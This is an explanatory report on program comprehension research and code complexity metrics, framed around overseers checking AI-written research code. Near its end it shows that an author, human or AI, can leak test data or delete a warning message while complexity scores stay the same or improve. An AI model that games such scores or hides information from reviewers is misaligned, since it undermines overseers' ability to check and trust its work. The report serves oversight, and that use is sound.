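# Measuring Code Readability and Human Understanding of Programs

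## What readability, complexity and understanding mean for code

Program comprehension is the part of software engineering research that studies how people work out what code does. The field dates from the late 1970s and has a practical motive, since programmers spend far more time reading code than writing it. *Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) describes two field studies of how much time developers spend understanding code. The first recorded 740 working sessions of 18 developers and found that it took about 70 percent of their time. The second followed 78 professionals at two Chinese companies and found a share of about 58 percent. Editing takes only about 5 percent, according to *From Code Complexity Metrics to Program Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2023).

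The same problem arises when an AI system hands over research code, meaning code that trains an AI model, changes it or runs experiments on it. Somebody then has to judge whether the overseers, who must check the code before anyone relies on it, can understand it. That judgment could be based on a score computed from the code's text, the overseers' own reports, or a test of their understanding. These measures often disagree, partly because they measure different properties.

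### Readability, complexity and understandability

Readability is how easy code looks to read. It depends on surface features such as names, indentation, line length, comments and blank lines, and researchers usually measure it by asking people for ratings. Complexity is a property of the code's structure, such as the number of separate routes a run can take or how deeply conditions nest, and a tool can count these things without a reader. Understandability is how easily a given kind of reader can work out what the code does. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues, 2026) judges it by whether developers can build a correct mental model of the code, which depends on what they already know about the subject and the software libraries involved. Many papers call understandability "comprehensibility".

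In practice, researchers use these terms more loosely. In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer (2010) asked 120 students to rate readability, defined as their own judgment of how easy a block of code is to understand. Feitelson points out that such ratings measure perceived understandability. In *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022) surveyed 95 experiments and found seven that used "readability" while testing comprehension. What participants did is a safer guide to what a study measured than the paper's title.

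*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, by Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, distinguishes readability from understandability using four lines of Java from a program that communicates with a web server.

| Line of code | What it does |
|---|---|
| `AsyncHttpClient client = new AsyncHttpClient();` | Creates an object that can send web requests |
| `String cookies = CookieManager.getInstance().getCookie(url);` | Fetches the cookies (small stored texts) for a web address |
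| `Log.e(TAG, cookies);` | Writes the cookies to a log |
| `client.addHeader(SM.COOKIE, cookies);` | Attaches the cookies to the requests |

The lines are short and the names are plain English. Scalabrino and colleagues expect that any developer would call the snippet readable, and that every readability metric in the literature they review would rate it that way. But `getCookie`, in the second line, belongs to a library whose code is not shown, and someone who has never used it cannot tell whether the call might stop with an error, return nothing, or change something elsewhere in the program. If it returns nothing, the last two lines have no text to work with. A reader would need documentation or experience to know whether that can happen. Code that trains AI models consists largely of calls like this one, so an overseer may find every line readable and still not know, for example, whether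 a loading function shuffles the data.

Scalabrino and colleagues add the example of a method from an Android app, which may be clear to an Android developer but obscure to a Java developer who has never written for Android. Any score computed from the method's text alone would be the same for both developers.

Complexity also differs from understandability. Rong and colleagues note that structurally complex code can be clear to a developer who recognises its pattern. Code can also be harder to understand without being more complex. In part of an experiment that Feitelson describes, professional developers read variants of a `for` loop, which repeats a step a set number of times, and listed the values its counter would take. Loops that count up and loops that count down have the same number of branches, and so the same complexity by the most common measure. Developers nevertheless took about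 4 seconds longer, an increase of a quarter, when the loop counted down, and their error rate rose by around 10 percentage points.

Buse and Weimer relate readability to complexity using a distinction from the software engineer Fred Brooks. They call complexity "essential" because it comes from the problem the program has to solve, and readability "accidental" because the programmer controls it. A human or AI author can therefore tidy a program's names and layout without making the problem any simpler.

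### How people read programs

Two accounts of program reading date from the field's first years, and researchers still use both. The bottom-up account comes from Shneiderman and Mayer's *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior* (1979). In this account, long-term memory holds the rules of particular languages and general programming ideas, and the reader builds an interpretation of the program in working memory. Readers recognise what a group of statements does, treat the group as one chunk, and join chunks into larger ones, rather than absorbing the program character by character. For example, if code sets a total to zero, adds up a list of errors and divides by the number of errors, a practised reader stores all that as "average error", then combines it with the lines that follow into "stop training when the average error stops falling".

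In the top-down account, which Ruven Brooks set out in 1978 and 1983, the reader first guesses what the program does, based on its name or on familiarity with the subject, and then looks in the code for evidence. Features that suggest or confirm a guess, such as a descriptive function name or a familiar sequence of lines, are called beacons. For example, someone who opens a file named `train` expects a loop that feeds data to a model and adjusts the model, and can go straight to the parts of the loop that usually differ between projects.

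Guessing what code does from a familiar pattern is quicker when the guess is right, but Feitelson's loop experiment shows how often readers can get it wrong. The ordinary loop starts at 0 and stops just before *n*. Developers who read it correctly took about 17 seconds on average, and around 10 percent of all readers got it wrong. When the loop started at 1 and stopped one step earlier, correct answers took about as long, but more than half of the readers answered incorrectly. In Feitelson's view, many saw a `for`, expected the usual loop and answered for that one.

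Names can mislead in the same way. In another study that Feitelson describes, nine professional developers read six functions from popular open-source projects, some with the original names and some with the names replaced by the letters a, b, c. For one function, readers who had the original names needed 2 to 7 minutes, while the others needed 12 to 22. For three of the six, the names saved no time, and all four misreadings that Feitelson reports for these came from people who had the original names. One of these functions swapped individual characters but received them as "strings", and readers took it to replace one whole string with another. Nine people are too few to show how common this is. The programmers who wrote such popular code were presumably trying to choose good names, which suggests that the problem is a mismatch between what the writer meant by a name and what the reader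 understood.

How a person reads code depends largely on prior knowledge. Novices tend to work bottom-up because they lack the background to form good guesses, while experienced developers recognise beacons and familiar patterns and can work top-down, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025). However, Wyrich's history of the field includes a 1987 experiment in which even expert programmers understood the order of execution before the purpose, and a later one in which developers read mainly top-down but switched to reading line by line where their guesses failed. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) summarises the current view that developers switch between the two approaches depending on task and context.

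How much of a program people read also affects how well they understand it. Wyrich recounts a study in which some developers traced the flow of data through the whole program, while others read only the parts they thought relevant to the change they had to make. The first group learned how the parts interact when the program runs, and they made the change more successfully. An overseer short of time will probably read only the parts that seem relevant.

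Most of the experimental evidence concerns code snippets and bottom-up reading. Wyrich and colleagues surveyed only such experiments, and in 15 of the 95, the researchers forced bottom-up reading, for example by disguising names or removing comments. Results from such experiments apply only loosely to an expert reading a familiar kind of program with its names intact.

### What counts as having understood

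Researchers studied program comprehension for decades without an agreed definition of it. In 2023, Wyrich proposed defining it as a person's "intentional act and degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code". The act is the process of reading, guessing and checking, and the accomplishment is the understanding that results. Wyrich insists that this understanding is a matter of degree, although people treat it as yes or no in everyday speech.

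How well a reader understands a program depends on how closely their mental model matches the real program, given what they are trying to do. A person hunting for one fault needs a different model from a person who must explain the whole program, and a complete model is not always worth the effort. Wyrich also distinguishes between inferring what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended. For an overseer, the difference between what the code does and what it should do is often crucial. Someone may follow every step of a program that computes an accuracy figure and not realise that it uses the wrong data.

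Comprehension in this sense is a property of the reader, while understandability is a property of the code. Experimenters observe how well certain people understood a snippet and infer from that how understandable the snippet is. Any certificate for a piece of research code would rest on the same inference.

### Proxies for understanding

Nobody can observe understanding directly. Wyrich imagines a museum visitor who looks at a printed program for half a minute, finds a rhythm in it and announces that he understands it. A software engineer would doubt him but would need more evidence to show that he is wrong. Researchers therefore use proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for understanding. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy as a task that the reader performs together with a measure of the performance. Both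 parts matter, because a high share of correct answers means little if the questions were trivial. The paper also counts how often studies published up to March 2026 used each family of measure.

- Correctness, in 80 studies, is how well a reader's answers match the known facts about the code.
- Time, in 50 studies, is how long the reader takes, on the assumption that harder code takes longer.
- Subjective ratings, in 37 studies, are readers' own reports of how difficult the code was or how well they understood it.
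- Physiological measures, in 30 studies, record eye movements or brain activity during reading.
- Combined measures, in 6 studies, merge two of the others, as in the time taken to reach a correct answer.

Scores computed from the code alone, whether simple counts or the output of models trained on people's ratings, are less direct proxies because they don't require anyone to read the code being scored.

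The tasks are just as varied. The most common are answering questions about the code (37 studies), predicting its output (30) and summarising it (25). Finding a fault, which is closer to what an overseer does, is a task in 9 studies, and extending the code is a task in 4.

The choice of proxy for understanding can change a study's result. Scalabrino and colleagues distinguish perceived understanding, a reader's statement that they understood, from actual understanding, which they measure as the share of questions answered correctly. They use the term "deceptiveness" for cases where a reader claims to understand the code but fails the test. Wyrich reports that the few studies comparing common measures of comprehension mostly found no correlation between them. None of the 95 experiments that Wyrich and colleagues surveyed examined what comprehension leads to, such as better decisions about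 the code.

### How to read a correlation

Most of the evidence on whether one measure can stand in for another is a correlation, a number from -1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that the two measures rise together perfectly, 0 that they show no such relation, and -1 that one falls as the other rises. If readers rate five snippets for ease and then take a test on each, a correlation near 1 between ratings and scores means that the snippets rated easier also tended to get higher scores.

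| Snippet | Average ease rating | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40% |
| B | 2 | 50% |
| C | 3 | 45% |
| D | 4 | 60% |
| E | 5 | 55% |

Kendall's tau uses only the order. Five snippets make ten pairs. In eight of them the snippet with the higher rating also has the higher test score, and in two (B with C, D with E) the order is reversed. Tau is the difference divided by the number of pairs:

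$$\tau = \frac{8 - 2}{10} = 0.6$$

Pearson's r uses the sizes of the numbers and asks how nearly the points lie on a straight line. For each snippet one multiplies the rating's distance from the average rating by the test score's distance from the average score. The sum of these products, here 40, is then divided by a term for the spread of the two measures:

$$r = \frac{40}{\sqrt{10 \times 250}} = 0.8$$

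So the same ten numbers give 0.6 on one scale and 0.8 on the other. Spearman's rho, a third version, is Pearson's r applied to the ranks, and here it is also 0.8.

Buse and Weimer compared individual raters with the average of all raters and obtained a tau of 0.44 and an r of 0.56 from the same judgments. When both variables are normally distributed, an r of 0.5 corresponds to a tau of about 0.33. A tau from one paper therefore can't be compared directly with an r from another.

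Verbal labels for correlation strength have the same problem. Scalabrino and colleagues, who use tau, ignore the sign and call values below 0.1 no correlation, 0.1 to 0.3 small (or weak), 0.3 to 0.7 medium, and 0.7 or more strong. Buse and Weimer say that in studies of people, a Pearson or Spearman value above 0.5 is usually considered moderate to strong. These labels are conventions, and none of them establishes how high a correlation must be for a measure to be good enough to rely on.

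The strength of the evidence from a given tau also depends on the number of snippets. Eight snippets make 28 pairs, and if two rankings agree on 26 of them and reverse the other 2, tau is 0.86. That is the highest value Arvan and colleagues found when they compared 14 proxies, measured on students, with senior engineers' ranking of eight snippets. A tau of 0.5 on eight snippets is much weaker evidence, since shuffling them at random produces a value at least that high about one time in eighteen.

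An overseer mainly needs to know how well readers understand the code, and even a perfect correlation between ratings and test scores would not establish that. If every test score in the table were halved, the best snippet would get 30 percent instead of 60, but tau and r would not change. The ratings would still put the snippets in nearly the right order of difficulty, even though readers would fail most of the questions on every snippet.

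## Comprehension tasks: testing what a reader has understood

To test whether people understand a piece of code, experimenters ask them to do something with it that should be impossible without understanding it. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, compares this to a game in which anyone who claims to understand the code has to prove it. The task therefore defines what "understanding" means in that experiment, and Wyrich points out that most researchers offer no other definition.

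### Running an experiment

Hofmeister and colleagues tested whether developers understand code faster when variable names are whole words, abbreviations or single letters. Wyrich and colleagues use this study as the worked example in their survey of 95 experiments. Hofmeister's team wrote their own snippets, each containing a defect, and recruited professional developers through social media and industry conferences. Each developer worked online through 6 snippets from a pool of 18 variants and saw all three naming styles. The team measured how long developers took to find the defect. The clock stopped when developers signalled that they were ready to answer, before they could enter anything, so slow typing did not count against them. Developers found defects fastest when the names were whole words.

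Code that is too easy or too hard can spoil the result of a comprehension task. Feitelson describes a 22-line vehicle program that only increases one number up to a limit, so a question about it would mostly test whether people can find the one line that matters. How hard code is depends on who reads it. An 11-line function that manipulates individual bits is incomprehensible to someone who has never seen those operations.

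Real code may rely on knowledge that its programmers had and the participants lack, such as what the code is for. Code written for an experiment can give the answer away. One team planted a fault in a class that converts variable names from one style to another, by making it call a function that puts a letter in lower case instead of the one that capitalises it. The class didn't call the lower-case function anywhere else and never called the capitalising one, so an alert reader could have found the fault without following the conversion.

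When researchers split participants into groups, differences in experience can bias the results, because a stronger group will make its version of the code look clearer. Researchers usually address this by giving every participant every condition, as Hofmeister and colleagues did, so that each person is compared with themselves. Of the 94 experiments in the survey that fit this classification, 69 did this. The other 25 used separate groups, and only 6 of those balanced the groups by experience or skill.

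When people read several snippets, the order can also affect the results. They often need a task or two to learn what the experimenter wants, and later they tire. Those who do badly may also drop out, leaving stronger readers to answer the last questions. Feitelson recommends random order and suggests discarding the first result. About a third of the 69 experiments took no such precaution with order.

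Scoring is simple when the answer is a program's output, since a computer can check it. Scoring an explanation in words requires a marking key, several judges and a rule for settling their disagreements. One team asked for explanations of a program that lists how often each word occurs in a text, and gave a third of the marks for each of three points: that the program counts occurrences, that it prints each distinct word, and that the count appears beside the word.

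### What each task shows

Asking readers to predict a program's output is popular because the answers are easy to mark, but readers can find the output by executing the instructions one at a time, without understanding what they are for. Someone could work out that a program prints 0.25 without realising that 0.25 is an average error. Feitelson therefore counts the task as a test of interpretation, meaning knowledge of what individual instructions do. It becomes a test of comprehension if the experimenter removes the code before asking the question, because the reader must then have formed an idea of what the whole program does.

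Asking readers what code is for tests their grasp of its purpose more directly than asking them to trace it, which means following its steps to a result. Kasto and Whalley (2013) found that complexity metrics correlated with programming students' success at tracing code but not with their success at explaining it. A likely reason is that the metrics count branches and loops, which make tracing slower and more error-prone, whereas explaining depends on recognising a goal. If so, a metric that predicts how well people work out a program's output may still reveal little about whether an overseer could say what the program is for.

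Questions about purpose can also be too narrow. Scalabrino and colleagues asked what a variable name meant or why the code called a certain function, but Feitelson doubts that answering such questions correctly shows full understanding.

In a fill-in-the-blank task, the reader supplies a missing piece of code. In a well-known early experiment, Soloway and Ehrlich asked programmers to insert "less than" or "greater than" into code that found the smallest of a set of numbers. The code stored the result in a variable named `max`, and the only clue to its real purpose was that the variable started at a large number instead of zero. Soloway and Ehrlich wanted to test the rule that a variable's name should reflect its function. Feitelson objects that the name contradicted the function, so a wrong answer might mean only that the programmer had trusted the name.

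How much a fault-finding task shows about a reader's understanding depends on the fault. People can spot a missing bracket by scanning the page, but to notice that a program calls the wrong function, they need to know what the program is meant to do. Feitelson also separates errors of commission, where the code contains something wrong, from errors of omission, where something is missing. A reader can find an omission only by comparing the code with what they expect it to contain. For example, if a program trains a model and then tests it, every line may be correct even though nobody wrote the step that removes the test examples from the training data.

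Extending a program is the most demanding of these tasks, because the reader has to find where the change belongs and work out how it will affect the rest of the program. If the experimenter points to the function that needs changing, the reader no longer has to do either. An experiment that includes both steps requires large programs and a lot of time. Wilson and colleagues gave graduate students change requests for programs of about 100,000 lines, and other researchers have proposed hiring professionals for days or months.

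Whatever the task, participants tend to understand only as much as it demands. Feitelson advises researchers to look for shortcuts before running the experiment and to set several different tasks. Of the 95 papers in the survey, 66 used only one broad category of task.

### Time against correctness

Speed and accuracy do not always go together, and the loop experiment described earlier gives a reason to measure them separately. Counting down mainly slowed readers, while an unusual start or end mainly caused errors. Feitelson interprets time as reflecting how difficult the code is, and errors as reflecting how far it departs from what the reader expects.

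Many researchers nevertheless want a single score. One option is to divide the share of correct answers by the time taken. Scalabrino and colleagues, in their test of 121 metrics, instead multiplied correctness by the time a reader saved relative to the slowest participant:

$$\text{score} = \text{share correct} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{time}}{\text{longest time}}\right)$$

Suppose Ana gets 90 percent right in 6 minutes and Ben gets 60 percent right in 3. If the slowest participant took 10 minutes, Ana scores 0.36 and Ben 0.42. If the slowest participant took 30 minutes, Ana scores 0.72 and Ben 0.54. A third person's time has reversed their order, and Feitelson also criticises this sensitivity to outliers. Someone checking research code before others rely on it would usually prefer Ana in either case.

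### Atoms of confusion

Some of the most precise evidence on misreading comes from very small pieces of code. In *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code* (2017), Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues looked for "atoms of confusion", the smallest patterns that lead programmers to a wrong conclusion about what code does. They counted a person as confused if that person predicted the code's output incorrectly.

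They took candidates from winners of the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, whose entrants compete to write the most confusing program in the language C. A pattern went on the list if two researchers both thought it confusing, which gave 19 candidates. For each, the team wrote three pairs of tiny programs. One program in each pair contained the pattern, and the other produced the same output without it. Here are the central lines of one pair:

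```c
/* with the pattern */
#define M1 64 - 1
V1 = M1 * 2;

/* without it */
V1 = 64 - 1 * 2;
```

The `#define` line makes C paste the text `64 - 1` wherever `M1` appears. The calculation becomes `64 - 1 * 2`, which equals 62 because multiplication comes first. A reader who takes `M1` to be the number 63 will answer 126.

The project's web page, *Existence Experiment*, describes the test in detail. The 73 participants had at least three months' experience of C or C++, and most were students at large North American universities. Each predicted the output of 84 programs, between 3 and 22 lines long, drawn in pairs from a pool of 126. The variables had neutral names such as `V1`, and the team avoided complicated arithmetic so that errors would come from the pattern itself. Eight participants worked under supervision and the rest worked online.

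Fifteen of the 19 candidates caused significantly more errors than their plain equivalents. The worst was `013`. A leading zero tells C to read a number in base 8, so `013` means eleven, and the share of correct answers was 60 percentage points lower than with `11`. The weakest confirmed atom was `if (4 % 2)`, which relies on the reader knowing that C treats zero as false. It lowered the share of correct answers by 10 points compared with a version that spelled out the comparison with zero. The macro pattern in the example had an effect size of 0.36, on a scale where 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large. Four candidates made no significant difference, including pointer arithmetic (calculations on memory addresses), a feature of C with a bad reputation.

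A second experiment tested whether the patterns matter in longer code. According to *Impact Experiment*, 43 programmers worked out the output of contest-winning programs of 14 to 84 lines. They saw a program either nearly as written or with the known atoms removed, never both versions. Without the atoms, they gave up one-quarter as often and were five times as likely to get everything right. Some confusion remained, partly because many participants did not know that C sets certain variables to zero when the programmer gives no value.

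The patterns also appear in ordinary software, not just in contest entries written to be confusing. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) examined 14 large C and C++ projects and found an atom about once every 23 lines. Atoms were also strongly associated with changes that fix bugs, but that alone does not show that they cause bugs, since difficult parts of a program may be more likely to contain both.

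A correct prediction may not prove understanding, even of code this small. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) had 5 students and 9 professionals each work through eight of the snippets while explaining their reasoning aloud. Seven of the participants' 17 errors came partly or wholly from something other than the atom in question, such as a lapse of attention or ignorance of another rule.

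Other programmers answered correctly by luck. One believed that C gives "and" (`&&`) and "or" (`||`) equal priority and reads them from left to right. C actually evaluates "and" first, but both rules give "true" for `0 && 1 || 2`. He would probably have been wrong about `2 || 1 && 0`. He also could not work out the remainder when 10 is divided by 3, but he answered correctly because the output depended only on whether the remainder was zero. Gopstein and colleagues conclude that experiments that score only the output may underestimate misunderstanding, and they question whether such scores are enough to study comprehension.

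In the main replication, *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, Langhout and Aniche (2021) translated all but seven of the C patterns, which had no Java equivalent, and added two patterns involving misleading indentation. Their participants were 132 computer science students, mostly in their first year. Overall, about 37 percent of answers were wrong when the code contained an atom and between 13 and 14 percent when it did not. Seven of the 14 patterns had a statistically significant effect.

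They report that participants were "2.7 up to 56 times more likely" to err on those seven, but these figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference when errors are common. For one pattern with an odds ratio of 11, the error rate nearly tripled, from 29 to 81 percent. The figure of 56 comes from 17 errors in 33 answers compared with none in 26, and its confidence interval runs from 3 to 999.

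Langhout and Aniche also showed students both versions side by side and asked which was more confusing. The table compares their answers with the error rates for five patterns. Each percentage is based on 18 to 42 answers.

| Pattern | Wrong with pattern | Wrong without it | Found the pattern more confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in base 8, as in `013` | 80% | 45% | 28% |
| Decimal cut to a whole number, so that 1.99 becomes 1 | 57% | 5% | 29% |
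| "And" or "or" used to decide whether a step runs | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| `if` statement without braces to mark where it ends | 41% | 13% | 93% |
| Multiplication used in place of "and" | 14% | 0% | 71% |

The students disliked the multiplication trick but mostly read it correctly. They had little objection to the truncated decimal, though more than half of them misread it. Unfamiliar-looking code may make people careful, whereas familiar-looking code with an unexpected meaning gives them no reason to slow down. An overseer who checks only the parts that look confusing would miss the errors this causes.

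*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) reports that researchers have since found similar effects in other languages, including Python. The patterns vary by language, so a list made for C is of limited use elsewhere.

### How an invented score changes ratings

Tests take time to write and mark, and many experimenters ask readers for a rating instead. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) examined how easily a number on the screen can shift such ratings. They expected an anchoring effect, the well-documented tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a value they have just seen.

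The researchers analysed results from 43 master's students in software engineering. Each student read three Java methods from widely used open-source libraries, adjusted to have the same score on a standard complexity metric. For five inputs per method, the students wrote down what the method would return and what it should return according to its documentation. They then rated how hard the method was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard).

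The researchers showed a made-up "understandability" value next to the code, on the same scale. Twenty students saw a 4 beside every method, and 23 saw an 8. If anyone asked, the instructor said that experts had developed the metric.

Students who saw the 4 gave the identical code an average total rating of 15.4 out of 30, while those who saw the 8 gave it 20.8. These totals work out to about 5.1 and 6.9 per method. The difference is 1.29 standard deviations, a large effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.97.

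The groups' ratings differed, but both averaged 0.37 on the combined score for correctness and time given above. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It also had no control group that was given neither number, so it can't show whether the 4 lowered ratings, the 8 raised them, or both.

Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, added the missing group and made the hint less prominent. They recruited 206 students and 50 professionals, who each rated one snippet online on a scale from 1 to 10. Before rating it, some read that an "expert system" had given the code a 3, some read that it had given an 8, and the rest saw no score. On the harder of two snippets, students' average rating was 4.7 if they had seen the 3, 5.3 if they had seen no score and 6.2 if they had seen the 8.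 On the easier snippet, the students' median rating was 2 in all three groups, so a hint may have little effect on how people rate code that is plainly simple.

The snippet's actual difficulty had about two and a half times as much influence as the hint. Professionals seemed as susceptible to the hint as students, although one of the groups compared had only two professionals. The experiment did not test understanding.

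The result matters for anyone checking a readability score against human judgment. If reviewers see the score first, their ratings will drift towards it, so agreement between the two is poor evidence that the score is any good. The same would happen to overseers whose software displayed a score beside the code they were judging.

### Who takes part and what they read

The experiments surveyed by Wyrich and colleagues cover a narrow range of people and programs. The median experiment had 34 participants. Just over half of the papers tested only students, and fewer than one in ten tested only professionals. Of the 95 papers, 45 used Java, 14 used C, and 10 each used C++ and Pascal. The survey covers papers only up to 2019, so it may understate newer practices, such as running experiments online.

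The code in these tasks is short. One team used snippets of 3 to 24 lines, another aimed for 30 to 70, and a third thought 50 to 100 ideal. In the mid-1980s researchers could present a 250-line program as a complete system, but Feitelson notes that this is now about the size of a single class in a larger program. Researchers wrote at least some of the snippets themselves in 38 studies and used code from open-source projects in 22. They used private code from industry in only three.

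Researchers also tend to leave out the features that make specialist code hard. In 19 studies they chose snippets that made sense without surrounding code, and in 25 they wanted code that suited beginners. Ten studies avoided subjects that needed special knowledge, and four avoided heavy use of library functions. These choices are sensible for isolating the effect of something like a variable name, but they rule out most code that trains AI models, which relies heavily on library calls.

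Relying on students probably inflates error rates, at least for questions about the rules of a language. In the think-aloud study, the five students got 14 of their 40 snippets wrong (35 percent), while the nine professionals got 3 of 72 wrong (4 percent). Both groups were small, and most of the snippets had already confused people in the earlier experiment. Even so, the gap suggests that a test of whether particular overseers understand a program should use people with experience similar to theirs.

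## Complexity metrics: scores counted from the code

Most complexity metrics are simple counts of things such as lines or branches. Flater, Black and colleagues (2016) point out that people use these counts as indicators of much more abstract qualities. Their main advantage is that they take very little time to compute. In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) described a tool that could process a year of one programmer's code in about 20 minutes. Researchers have since proposed hundreds of metrics, but Feitelson thinks the most influential are still those from the 1970s and early 1980s.

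It is easiest to compare the metrics on a single piece of code. This Python function trains an image classifier for one step and then measures its accuracy:

```python
def train_step(model, train_data, test_data):
    mean, spread = stats(train_data)
    total = 0
    for image, label in train_data:
        scaled = (image - mean) / spread
        error = model.loss(scaled, label)
        if error < 100:
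            total = total + error
        else:
            print("skipped", label)
    model.update(total)
    return model.accuracy(test_data, mean, spread)
```

Here `stats` returns the average and the spread of a data set. The loop uses them to normalise every training image, which puts the images on a common scale. It then adds up the model's errors that are below 100. `update` adjusts the model, and the last line measures accuracy on test images the model did not train on.

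### Lines and branches

The simplest metric is the number of lines of code, usually excluding blank lines and comments. It rests on the assumption that more text means more to read and remember. The example has 12 lines.

McCabe wanted to know when a program had become too complicated to test and should be split up. Some companies limited programs to 50 lines or two pages. He objected that a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive `if` statements can have 33.5 million routes through it. Counting every route is impractical, because a program with a loop may have infinitely many. McCabe therefore counted only independent routes, a minimal set that can be combined to produce all the others.

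To find this number, one draws the program as a graph. Each node is a block of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. Cyclomatic complexity is then

$$v = e - n + 2p$$

where *e* is the number of edges, *n* the number of nodes and *p* the number of separate graphs. For a single function *p* is 1, and it is larger when one scores a main program together with its subroutines.

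The training function has six blocks: the lines before the loop, the loop's first line, the lines inside the loop up to the `if`, the two branches of the `if`, and the lines after the loop. Seven edges join them, so the score is 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. McCabe also proved that the score equals the number of decisions plus one. The `for` and the `if` are two decisions, which again gives 3. A condition that joins two tests with "and" counts as two decisions, and a choice among *N* cases counts as *N* − 1.

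McCabe suggested a maximum complexity score of 10 per function, which he called "reasonable, but not magical". In support, he described a set of routines from a graphics program, some of which scored between 16 and 64. The project's members had picked the set because it was troublesome, and their ranking of the routines by reliability closely matched the ranking by complexity. However, McCabe gave no figure for the match and did not test whether anyone understood the code. Using his score to measure understanding also assumes that readers have to think through each independent route through the code and that every decision adds the same amount of work.

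### Symbols and data

Maurice Halstead's metrics, also from the 1970s, treat a program as a string of symbols. Under a common rule, given in *Halstead's Software Science*, fixed symbols and reserved words are operators, and everything else, including names and numbers, is an operand. By this rule, the training function contains 44 operators of 16 kinds, such as `=`, `for` and the comma. It also contains 38 operands of 19 kinds, such as `model` and `100`.

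Halstead's volume is the total number of symbols multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different ones. IBM's *Halstead effort* gives this formula together with those for difficulty and effort. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of different operators and operands, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the totals, then for the training function

$$V = (N_1 + N_2)\log_2(n_1 + n_2) = 82 \times \log_2 35 \approx 421$$

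$$D = \frac{n_1}{2} \times \frac{N_2}{n_2} = \frac{16}{2} \times \frac{38}{19} = 16$$

$$E = D \times V \approx 6{,}730$$

The logarithm is the number of yes-or-no choices needed to pick one symbol out of 35 by repeatedly halving the list, which is about five. Volume is therefore roughly the number of choices needed to write down all 82 symbols. Difficulty rises with the number of different operators and with how often each operand recurs.

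Halstead interpreted effort as the mental work of writing or maintaining the program. Flater (2018), in *'Software Science' revisited*, objects that this turns counts of symbols into counts of "unobservable mental events", making the effort metrics less plausible than those that only describe the code. A programmer who reads `total` recognises the word without searching a list. Halstead scores also depend on the counting rule. IBM's tool counts types of statement as operators, so its volumes cannot be compared with the volume above.

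DepDegree is a count of data dependencies. For each statement *s*, one counts the assignments that could have supplied the values it uses, *d(s)*, and then adds up the results:

$$\text{DepDegree} = \sum_s d(s)$$

In the example, `total = total + error` has three dependencies: the zero that `total` starts with, the sum from the previous pass through the loop, and the error just calculated. The metric assumes that readers must remember where each value came from. Code with no branches can therefore have a high DepDegree.

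### Cognitive Complexity

The company SonarSource, which makes tools for checking code, introduced Cognitive Complexity as an alternative to McCabe's score. Campbell (2021), in *Cognitive Complexity*, argues that McCabe's metric is good at showing how many tests a function needs but poor at showing how hard it is to understand. Her metric follows three rules:

- Add 1 for each break in the code's flow from top to bottom, such as a loop or an `if`.
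- Add 1 more for each level of nesting when one such structure sits inside another.
- Add nothing for shorthand that makes several statements readable as one, such as a call to a well-named function.

In the training function, the `for` adds 1. The `if` adds 2, because it is inside the loop. The `else` adds only 1, since Campbell reasons that readers already made the mental effort to follow the nesting when they read the `if`. The total is 4.

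The nesting rule affects scores the most. Five `if` statements in a row score 5, but five nested inside one another score 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. McCabe's method gives 6 in both cases. Campbell compares a function that sums prime numbers using nested loops with one that turns a number into a word using a `switch` statement. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4, but their Cognitive Complexity scores are 7 and 1, respectively.

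Campbell based these rules on programmers' intuition instead of a mathematical model. Her main evidence was the metric's 77 percent acceptance rate in 22 open-source projects, judged by whether the team fixed the code it flagged. This shows that developers found the warnings reasonable, but not that the new code was easier to understand. A later meta-analysis, *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020), found that the metric correlates with reading time and ratings, but the results for correct answers were mixed.

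### A different experiment with the same scores

Now suppose that the author of the training function changes one word in the second line:

```python
    mean, spread = stats(test_data)
```

The function now scales its training images using statistics from the test images. This leaks information about the test data into training, so the accuracy the function returns is no longer a fair measure of how the model would do on new images. The leak may be too small to matter or large enough to spoil the result, depending on the data.

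None of the scores changes. The function still has 12 lines and 82 symbols, and the number of different operands stays at 19 because both names already appear elsewhere in the function. DepDegree stays the same because the line still depends on one of the function's inputs. The table also shows the scores if the author instead leaves the second line unchanged and deletes the `else` and the message about skipped images.

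| Metric | Original | Statistics from test data | Message deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Halstead volume | 421 | 421 | 370 |
| Halstead effort | 6,730 | 6,730 | 5,713 |
| Cognitive Complexity | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Without the message, an overseer who runs the function has no sign that it dropped any images. Yet four of the five scores improve. Campbell, in her blog post *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, expects programmers to try to improve any score a tool reports, and she chose her rules to reward good habits. But an author, human or AI, can also lower the score by removing something the overseer needs.

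### Where the counts go wrong

A long list of cases gets a high cyclomatic score even when it is easy to read. For example, a function that turns the numbers 1 to 12 into the names of the months scores 12, which is over McCabe's limit. McCabe noticed the problem and exempted large case statements from the limit. Campbell counts the entire list as 1.

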